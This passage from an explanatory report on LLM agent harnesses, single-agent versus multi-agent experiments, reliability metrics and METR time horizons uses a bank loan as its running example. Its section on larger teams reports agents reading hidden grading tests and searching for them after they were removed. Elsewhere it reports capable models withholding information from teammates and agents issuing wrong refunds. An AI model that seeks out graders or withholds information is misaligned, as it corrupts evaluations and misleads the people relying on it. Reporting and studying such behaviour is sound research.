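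Cost limits keep retry loops from running up a bill, and they can also cap the size of a tool's result. A CrewAI user asked for one database record, but the agent fetched ten thousand, which made the next request to the model too long to process. But a limit can also weaken a check. If the budget runs out before the critic opens page 6, escalating the case is safer than writing the memo.

To find the error, an investigator needs a log with the reader's original output, the summary, the version of the case file the analyst used, and the critic's timeout. A log of only the final messages would show that the reader reported $1,000 and that the analyst divided correctly.

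### Why familiar remedies work less well

Software engineers have long dealt with faults by retrying failed requests, checking that stored data is intact, and restoring a system to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues explain why all three methods work less well with agents.

An ordinary program that gets no reply can resend the same request with the same identifier, known as an idempotency key. If the first request went through, the service recognises the key and ignores the repeat. When an agent retries, its model writes the request again, and the new version may differ. Suppose the bank lets an agent pay out approved loans, and the confirmation of the bakery's $250,000 gets lost. When the agent retries, the model words the payment description differently, so a key computed from the request no longer matches, and the bank pays twice.

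Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks of this problem. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, attaching a key to every change reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

The harness therefore has to create and keep the key itself. In the procedure Jarmak describes, it saves the intended action and its key before sending the request. If the process crashes, its replacement reads the saved entry and repeats the request with the same key. The process can still crash after the payment goes through but before the harness records it. The bank's software cannot resolve this case alone, so either the receiving service must recognise the key or someone has to check the account.

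Stored text can be intact and still false. A database can confirm that nobody has altered the $1,000 since the reader saved it. The entry also matches the number on page 6, so a quick comparison with the source would not expose the error. Checking a workflow's structure can miss errors too. Ge and colleagues describe ZipperGen, which checks how data will flow through a workflow before running it, and note that an accepted workflow can still use the wrong arithmetic convention.

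Wang and colleagues recommend storing each fact with its source, version, time of observation and uncertainty, and linking it to the conclusions that depend on it. Somebody would still have to find the mistake in the bakery's payment, but correcting it to $12,000 a year would then also invalidate the ratio of 1.35 and the draft recommendation.

Rollback, which means returning to a saved state, is the least effective remedy for a mistake in a plan. Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge, from the traces of the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. The researchers did not rerun the agents to check these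 judgements.

No run in that sample changed an outside system, where a rollback is even less effective. If the researcher emails the bakery's accountant on Tuesday and the bank then restores Monday's state, the accountant still has the email. The restored agent has no record of sending it and may send another. Security researchers cited by Wang and colleagues have demonstrated a double payment after this kind of rollback.

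The bank could instead take a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, though the recipient may already have spent the money or acted on the email. It could also hold outgoing actions in a queue until all checks are complete. This prevents a half-finished run from affecting anyone outside, but a module that needs the accountant's reply will have to wait.

### Testing when runs differ

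A programmer normally reproduces a bug, changes the code and confirms that the same input now gives the right result. But an LLM can give different outputs for the same input. Chen and colleagues add that a failure may depend on a long history, the files on the user's machine or the version of the model, so developers often cannot reproduce what a user reported.

One successful run after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. If the summary drops the word "monthly" in 5% of runs, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The bank would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would also need to know the right answer. For example, it could make up an application with a monthly payment and check the annual total in the memo.

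Builders can run some tests without the model by replacing it with a script that returns an empty reply, leaves out a field or requests a tool that doesn't exist, then checking how the harness responds. Such tests can give the same result every time. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that developers included tests with only 47% of their fixes to the layer that communicates with models, compared with 66% of their fixes to orchestration. That layer had the most bugs, 101 of the 409.

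Tracing helps engineers locate a fault that a test or a user has revealed. Ge and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic could not tell why their research system missed readily available information until they added tracing. But 12 of the 409 framework bugs made traces incomplete or incorrect, including one that left the list of tools the model could choose from out of the trace.

With a good trace, a builder can replay a run exactly by feeding the recorded outputs of the models and tools back through the harness in order. This shows what the software did with the bakery's $1,000. Finding out what the analyst would have done with a better summary requires new model output, so the builder restores the word "monthly", restarts from that step and lets the model continue, preferably many times. Outside services need to be simulated, or the test will send the emails again.

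Jarmak proposes testing recovery by deliberately killing the process at five points, from before the work starts to after the system has saved the result, and checking whether the restarted system recognises actions it has already taken. The most informative crash happens after the system takes an outside action but before it records that action.

Tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, so builders also release new versions in stages. The bank could send 5% of applications to a new version and compare how often loan officers correct the memos from each version. It cannot wait years to see which loans fail, so it has to rely on these corrections, which miss any errors the officers don't notice. An update can also reach an agent halfway through a long task. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic dealt with this by running both versions side by side while it gradually moved traffic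 to the new one.

### Stronger models and simpler harnesses

Some builders expect better models to make much of this software unnecessary. A Codex user complained that the agent had overwritten changes to a file, and proposed that the harness check file versions first. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

Experiments from 2026 give this view some support. *RIFT* (2026) tested how well agents could reconstruct interactive simulated worlds. Three models from companies other than Anthropic scored between 18.0 and 43.8 under Claude Code, a full coding harness, and between 22.4 and 42.5 under a minimal loop with one command-line tool and an unshortened history. The model that scored lowest under Claude Code therefore did better with the simpler harness.

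Other results suggest the opposite. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in which changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. In *Harness^2* (2026), an improved harness raised the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash on coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. The score fell to 75.5 without the harness's stored skills, to 77.1 without its scripts, and to 79.3 without its prompt components.

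The disagreement is partly about which components are meant. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that stronger models will make detailed instructions and retrieval tricks unnecessary, because these compensate for a model's weaknesses. It considers this less likely for components that limit each agent's context or separate roles. An experiment with two small models in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) fits that division fairly well. For the larger model, removing a mid-run checkpoint, an exit check or a set of hard blocks made no clear difference, but removing the ledger and the controls that depended on it lowered its score on held-out tasks by 0.145 points. For the smaller model, however, removing the exit check reduced the share of held-out runs that delivered a result from 88% to 73%.

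*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compared three harnesses for developers and found that builders were removing components from one, DeepAgents, and adding session records and recovery features for long runs to another, Pi. It also notes that a harness built only to reach a benchmark score may never use such features. Benchmarks can therefore make them look unnecessary.

In the loan system, a stronger analyst might check whether $1,000 was a monthly figure without being told to, and the bank could then delete the instruction to check units. But no analyst can recover the word "monthly" from a summary that omits it, and a model without access to the account cannot determine whether a payment went through.

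## Experiments that compare one agent with several

Once the software connecting the modules works, a builder still has to decide how many agents to use. Comparisons of existing systems can mislead, because the team of agents often had more computing power, different instructions or better tools than the single agent. Several research groups have therefore run experiments that changed only how the agents worked together, or only which agent had which information.

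### One budget, five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four kinds of team (independent, centralised, peer-to-peer and hybrid). They tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks. Every configuration had the same instructions and tools and about the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The members of a team shared that budget, which also had to cover their messages.

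| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, peer-to-peer | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, peer-to-peer | about 56%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
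| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

The researchers report these differences relative to the single agent's score. The results range from an 80.8% gain for centralised teams in financial analysis to a 70.0% loss for independent agents in planning. The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%.

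The traces suggest why the two extremes are so far apart. In financial analysis, one agent followed news and regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material. In planning, each step depends on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third had substantial work to do.

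The bakery's loan application contains both kinds of work. The bank can have agents research the owner, the industry and the local market in parallel, but splitting the debt-service ratio calculation among them is more likely to do harm.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each arrangement magnifies mistakes, which they call error amplification. In the main version of this measure, they used the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. Independent agents scored 17.2, peer-to-peer teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4.

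Over the six benchmarks, the single agent failed on 53% of tasks and independent agents failed on 63%, which is 1.2 times as many, not 17 times. The researchers also divided each team's failure rate by the single agent's, and this ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3.

The order of the four teams still makes sense. Independent teams only joined their agents' outputs, so one agent's mistake went straight into the answer. In centralised teams, an orchestrator compared the outputs first, and agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline. Yet centralised teams succeeded on 46.3% of all tasks and the single agent on 46.6%, so the gains from checking and the losses from coordination roughly cancelled out.

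### How firm is the 45% threshold?

The researchers used these measurements to build a formula that predicts success from the strength of the model, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. According to the formula, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. At that point there is less room for improvement, but coordination still adds overhead.

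The formula explained only about 37% of the variation in success on configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added little. The full version ranked last of the four the researchers compared on AIC, a standard score that penalises extra terms.

It is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's capability alone. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a new benchmark remains difficult.

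The 45% threshold is only approximate. It is the ratio of two estimated effects, and one of them, the effect of adding agents, is not clearly different from zero. The statistical term for the loss of benefit was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the similarity of results within each benchmark. Some results in the table don't fit the threshold either. Peer-to-peer teams helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent already scored well above 45%, and orchestrators hurt performance on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored below 45%. Still, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two coding benchmarks, although each score was based on only 20 tasks.

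The journal version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with the same 260 configurations and the same fit. Its abstract describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which is about as strong a claim as the data can support. For the bank, the rule suggests measuring how well one agent does before paying for five.

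### The price of splitting information

The agents in that experiment all had the same tools. In a bank they may not, because the analyst cannot open the applicant's file and the researcher cannot see the accounts. Sun and colleagues measured what such a split costs. They gave a model a whole puzzle, then cut the same puzzle into two partial views and gave each view to a separate copy of the model. Neither view was enough to find the answer, but the copies could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two scores:

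tax(M, T) = s_full(M, T) − s_pair(M, T).

Here s_full is the average score of model M on task T when it is given all the information, and s_pair is the average score of the two copies. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average covers 50 runs. A model that scores 0.80 alone and 0.60 as a pair has a tax of 0.20, or a quarter of its solo score.

Across 32 tasks and 11 models, pairs scored an average of 28% lower than a single model. Scores fell most on finding a path through a maze, less on questions about family trees and networks, and least on scheduling and other assignment puzzles. On the assignment puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the single model. Marschak's argument rules out this result only for an ideal agent.

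In a control experiment, the researchers gave a single model both partial views without merging them, and it kept 93% to 99% of its score. The model could therefore combine the views easily. The conversation between the copies accounted for 80% to 86% of the loss.

Sun and colleagues divide a successful conversation into four stages and give an example of a failure at each:

- **Grounding.** Every claim should come from something that one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, an agent listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, which ended up in the route.
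- **Querying.** The agents should ask for what they lack. Two agents with six clues each took turns announcing clues and never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
- **Integration.** Someone should write down the combined facts before proposing an answer. Two agents in a maze agreed on the first move and ended the task after four messages, without ever combining their maps.
- **Re-derivation.** The partner should work through the proposed answer again. One agent drew a combined map, proposed a route through a cell that the map showed as a wall, and declared the task finished in the same message.

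An LLM sorted the conversations by these stages, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human experts in a sample of 100. It found problems at more than one stage in two-thirds of the failed runs.

The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, telling agents to name the source of each claim, ask a specific question early, state the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo their partner's reasoning before finishing. The instructions closed about 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 points. Conversations fell from 18 turns to 16, but the messages became longer. Since the models had not changed, at least that part of the loss came from conversational habits rather than a lack of ability.

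The same rules would suit the bakery's application, since the analyst would have to ask whether the $1,000 debt payment is monthly or annual. In most multi-agent pipelines, the analyst can't ask the reader such questions because the reader has already finished when the analyst starts.

### Two requests for the same code

Software, like puzzles, has the advantage that a program can grade it. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, introduced ParallACT, a set of 155 coding problems. Each problem has two requests, which come from two imaginary developers who do not know of each other and who each have an agent.

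In the 85 contradictory problems, the two requests call for different changes to the same piece of code. One developer may want a command to show only selected fields while the other wants compact output, and the obvious way of adding either option uses the same slot in the command. A solution that satisfies both exists, but merging two separate solutions does not produce it. In the 70 complementary problems, the agents have to agree on an interface. If one writes a function that returns a list and the other expects a dictionary, the code merges cleanly and then fails.

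Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the problems, 50 of them contradictory and 35 complementary. A run counted as a success only if the final code satisfied both requests.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| An orchestrator with both requests and two subagents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 and 1.18 |
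| One agent after the other, in the same code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 and 1.12 |
| Side by side, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 and 1.14 |
| Side by side, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% | 1.14 and 1.21 |
| Side by side, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 and 1.43 |
| Side by side, set checkpoints and separate inboxes | 32% | 77% | 2.23 and 1.39 |
| Side by side, messages plus the partner's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 and 1.31 |

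When the agents could run the tests as they worked, a single agent solved 98% of the contradictory problems but two unaware agents solved only 38%, so the fall from 62% to 16% does not reflect a lack of programming skill. When agents worked side by side on contradictory problems, 58% of the failures were cases in which each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests.

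Working in turns recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see what the first had done. Giving both agents another turn raised the cost without a clear benefit. When the second agent was also shown the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote its partner's work in 30% of handoffs, up from 15%, apparently because it treated the edits as failed attempts at its own task.

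The orchestrator's results were also fairly close to the single agent's, even though subagents wrote all the code. Success in this experiment seems to depend less on how many agents write code than on whether one agent has both requests before work starts.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a similar gap in *CooperBench*, with more favorable tasks. They gave pairs of agents 652 two-part coding tasks, told them they were working together and let them send messages at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing both parts.

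### Why messages recovered so little

In ParallACT, letting agents message each other freely raised success on contradictory problems from 16% to 20%, a gain of only two problems that may be due to chance. Having agents communicate at set checkpoints, with separate inboxes, raised success to 32%, but this used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent, which solved 62%.

The agents sent messages both ways in at least 94% of runs, and 88% of conversations on contradictory problems were about the right piece of code. But the agents checked for messages mostly at the start and end of their turns. About a third of the messages went unread, and agents read only 21% to 23% before their first edit, by which time they had often committed to a design.

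Agents reading messages late cannot be the whole explanation, because in CooperBench the software automatically put each message into the partner's next prompt. Messages made conflicts between the two agents' changes less frequent but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues blame vague, late and inaccurate messages, broken promises, and false assumptions about what the partner was doing.

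Mediratta and colleagues found that agents using a newer model had better conversations but similar trouble afterwards. On contradictory problems, 59% of the conversations ended in a concrete agreement, such as on names or on who would edit what. Some of these runs still failed because the agents used different variable names or quotation marks, or because each left the merging to the other.

Giving one agent responsibility for the disputed code helped. When the agents had each other's requests, they did this in 85% of conversations on contradictory problems. Runs in which they named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which turned the team back into a single agent.

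### Larger teams and named coordinators

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs by teams of up to sixteen agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent owned one step of an eight-step invoice calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed the question but did not settle it, because the rule fell between two steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The flood payout in the bakery's tax return is similar, because removing one-off income was neither the document reader's job nor the analyst's.

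Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not reliably improve success or make it the centre of the team's communication. Only that agent's prompt mentioned the role, so the others had no reason to report to it. This differs from a system in which the software puts an orchestrator in charge of all assignments and results.

Extra agents also created work. When eight agents shared a four-part specification, the four without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Requiring agents to write information to shared files cut output tokens by about 42% on this kind of task. On a task where files already carried most of the information, the requirement only added overhead.

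The teams in these runs could access the hidden tests used to grade their work, and some teams read them. Destefanis and Aste repeated the main conditions with the tests made inaccessible. The findings on coordinators and shared files still held, though agents still looked for the tests in four-fifths of runs.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a survival game that requires players to trade, fight and build together over thousands of steps. At the hardest level, teams earned on average about 6% of the possible reward. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but 4.2% for coordinated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%, which suggests that skill at the game and skill at working together are separate. Messages brought little benefit for the effort they took in the coding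 experiments, but in this game communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

### When several agents win

In the experiments, teams did better when their members could work on separate parts without having to agree on much along the way, as in the financial analysis. A team also has a better chance when a single agent often fails and someone with the full context compares the results. A team can do better on a particular problem even if its average score is lower. In an October 2026 test in a smart factory, the orchestrator scored 87% overall against 93%, but it alone fully solved one rerouting problem.

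Adding agents helps only up to a point. Kim and colleagues tested two models on web research, using up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer-to-peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

The results of a comparison also depend heavily on whether the team is limited to a single agent's computing budget. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, researchers at Stanford attributed most of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computing, with some exceptions. An equal budget is the fair comparison for a business that answers thousands of questions a day, each cheap to answer. It is too strict for a bank that would lose $20,000 on a bad loan and could easily afford ten times the tokens for a better memo. The bank should then compare the team with other uses of those tokens, such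 as a single agent that takes more time or checks its own draft.

Success rates also don't reflect the benefit of separate permissions, and none of these experiments measured it. The bank might accept a lower success rate to keep the researcher out of the bakery's accounts.

### Does the cost fall as models improve?

The collaboration tax fell steadily as model capability increased. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo score, and the strongest lost much less. If that trend continued, splitting information between agents would eventually lower scores only slightly.

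Other results make this doubtful. Six combinations of coding software and open-weight models also attempted ParallACT. On the contradictory problems among the 85 that all systems shared, these combinations solved an average of 72% with a single agent. Pairs of unaware agents solved between 16% and 28% across systems, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the bottom of that range. Unaware agents have to guess what the other will do, and being better at programming does not necessarily make them better at guessing.

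In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate failures of competence from failures of cooperation, and found that several capable models withheld information. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, while weaker models needed explicit rules for communicating.

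These findings are compatible if coordination involves several skills. Stronger models make fewer mistakes when they combine facts, which reduces the performance lost to coordination on puzzles where both agents have reason to share information. But they don't necessarily read messages in time, keep to an agreement or share information without being asked. Builders can work on these habits through prompts, software and training without waiting for a stronger model.

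Better models also reduce the need for a team. If a model's score on a task rises from 30% to 60%, it passes Kim and colleagues' threshold, and a second agent is less likely to help. Builders may then move on to harder tasks, where a single agent often fails and a team is again worth trying. Their experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and by late 2026 a single agent can do much of the work that might once have justified several.

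### From test tasks to loan decisions

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, but a bank does not know the right answer when it makes a loan decision. Researchers can therefore use them to estimate how often an agent will omit the word "monthly" when passing information to the analyst, but not how often a team of agents would recommend the wrong loans.

In the puzzles and in ParallACT, the two agents together always had everything they needed. A team preparing a loan decision may need a fact that none of its members has, such as how the owner plans to run two shops at once. It then has to notice the gap and ask the loan officer. These tests had no one in that role, so an agent would have gained nothing by stopping to ask.

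The design also excludes the tasks that builders most often want a team for. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one model could solve alone, because otherwise they could not have separated the losses caused by conversation from the difficulty of the task. But a bank may divide a file among agents because it is too long for one model to read carefully. The fair comparison is then with a single agent that reads a shortened file, and the team might lose less through conversation than the single agent loses through shortening.

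The choice of problems can also make several agents look worse than they would in everyday use. Mediratta and colleagues selected requests that conflict and did not try to estimate how often real ones do. If only one pair of requests in fifty conflicted, two unaware agents would do much better than 16% overall, though their failures would be harder to anticipate. The bank's modules may likewise agree on most applications and differ on the few with unusual income, where a loan officer would most need to know about the disagreement.

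## Repeated tests of how dependable agents are

The scores in these experiments are averages over many tasks, and an average does not show whether a loan officer can rely on the next memo. Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 loan applications right. The first fails only on the ten applications with irregular income, so the bank can send such files to a person. The second fails on ten applications that have nothing in common, and might fail on a different ten if the bank ran it again. An average also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a payment to the wrong account.

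In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences by running the same tasks repeatedly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with an airline's simulated customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

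They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded | Simulated faults with a probability of 20%, altered tool interfaces, five paraphrases of each task |
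| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two | Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | An LLM looked for violations in the runs |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

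### How the consistency score works

The score for consistent outcomes is

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task solved three times in five has p = 0.6 and scores 0.2², or 0.04, which is the lowest possible score with five runs. A task solved four times in five scores 0.36, and one solved every time scores 1.

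A task that the agent fails every time also gets a consistency score of 1. If the document reader counts the bakery's insurance payout as income on every run, it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. An agent that solves the same six of ten tasks on every run, and never the other four, has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each of the ten tasks on 60% of runs has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04.

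The second agent may still be the better choice for a programmer with a good test suite. If its runs are independent, at least one of five attempts at a task will succeed 99% of the time, though all five will succeed only 8% of the time. The programmer can use the tests to find an attempt that worked. A bank has no test that picks out the right credit memo from five, so it would do better with the first agent, once the bank knew which files not to give that agent.

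Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. For consistency, arithmetic partly supports this. If average accuracy is a, then C is at least (2a − 1)², so an agent that is right 95% of the time must score at least 0.81. But the 5% it gets wrong could still include the largest loans, or the agent could be as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

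### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, although the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

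Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order, which would make it harder for a bank's auditor to compare two traces of the same application. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always choose the same one.

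Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, though the test covered only a limited range of faults. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. Two loan officers who phrase the same request differently could therefore get different recommendations.

Safety improved markedly, with the newest models breaking fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common one across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the kind a bank would worry about most.

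These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and with only 26 τ-bench tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also distort the results by making an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. Predictability scores improved when the researchers removed the faulty tasks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

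### Why escalation needs more than calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

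A loan system that is right on 80 of 100 applications and reports 80% confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated. But a loan officer with time to review only 20 files would have to choose them at random, and would find four of the 20 errors on average. If every wrong decision had lower confidence than every right one, the officer could review the 20 least confident files and find all the errors. A rule that escalates uncertain cases works only to the extent that the system's confidence discriminates between right and wrong decisions.

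Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. A bank that relies on escalation therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better at picking out its doubtful cases, especially in open-ended work.

The researchers tested only the agents' self-reported confidence. A bank could instead run each application several times and escalate it when the recommendations disagree. That would catch the insurance payout if the document reader missed it on some runs, but not if the reader missed it every time.

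Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### How long a task can be

The half-life in Ord's analysis of METR's tests corresponds to the 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half. Length again means human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

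S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the work might need less.

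Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

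The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 when they appeared, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas the constant-hazard model predicts about a third. A logistic curve through both points gives a 90% horizon of about nine minutes. If the same ratio of 80% to 50% horizons applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours.

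METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher levels of success to do the same.

An agent may also succeed or fail consistently on many tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its consistency score on those tasks would be at least 0.67. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from not knowing which tasks it could do. A bank could reduce that uncertainty by repeatedly testing the agent on the kinds of files the bank handles.

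### How precise the horizons are

The trend is better established than any single horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks in the suite METR then used, and METR had often estimated rather than measured how long the longest ones take people. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

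ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

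Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

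### Work without an automatic grade

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that grades the result, unlike a bank's decision to lend. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts.

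METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

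Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, horizons derived from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index of model capability. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and if a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could not score above 80%. Both problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but together they would have to account for a factor of more than 30 to remove it.

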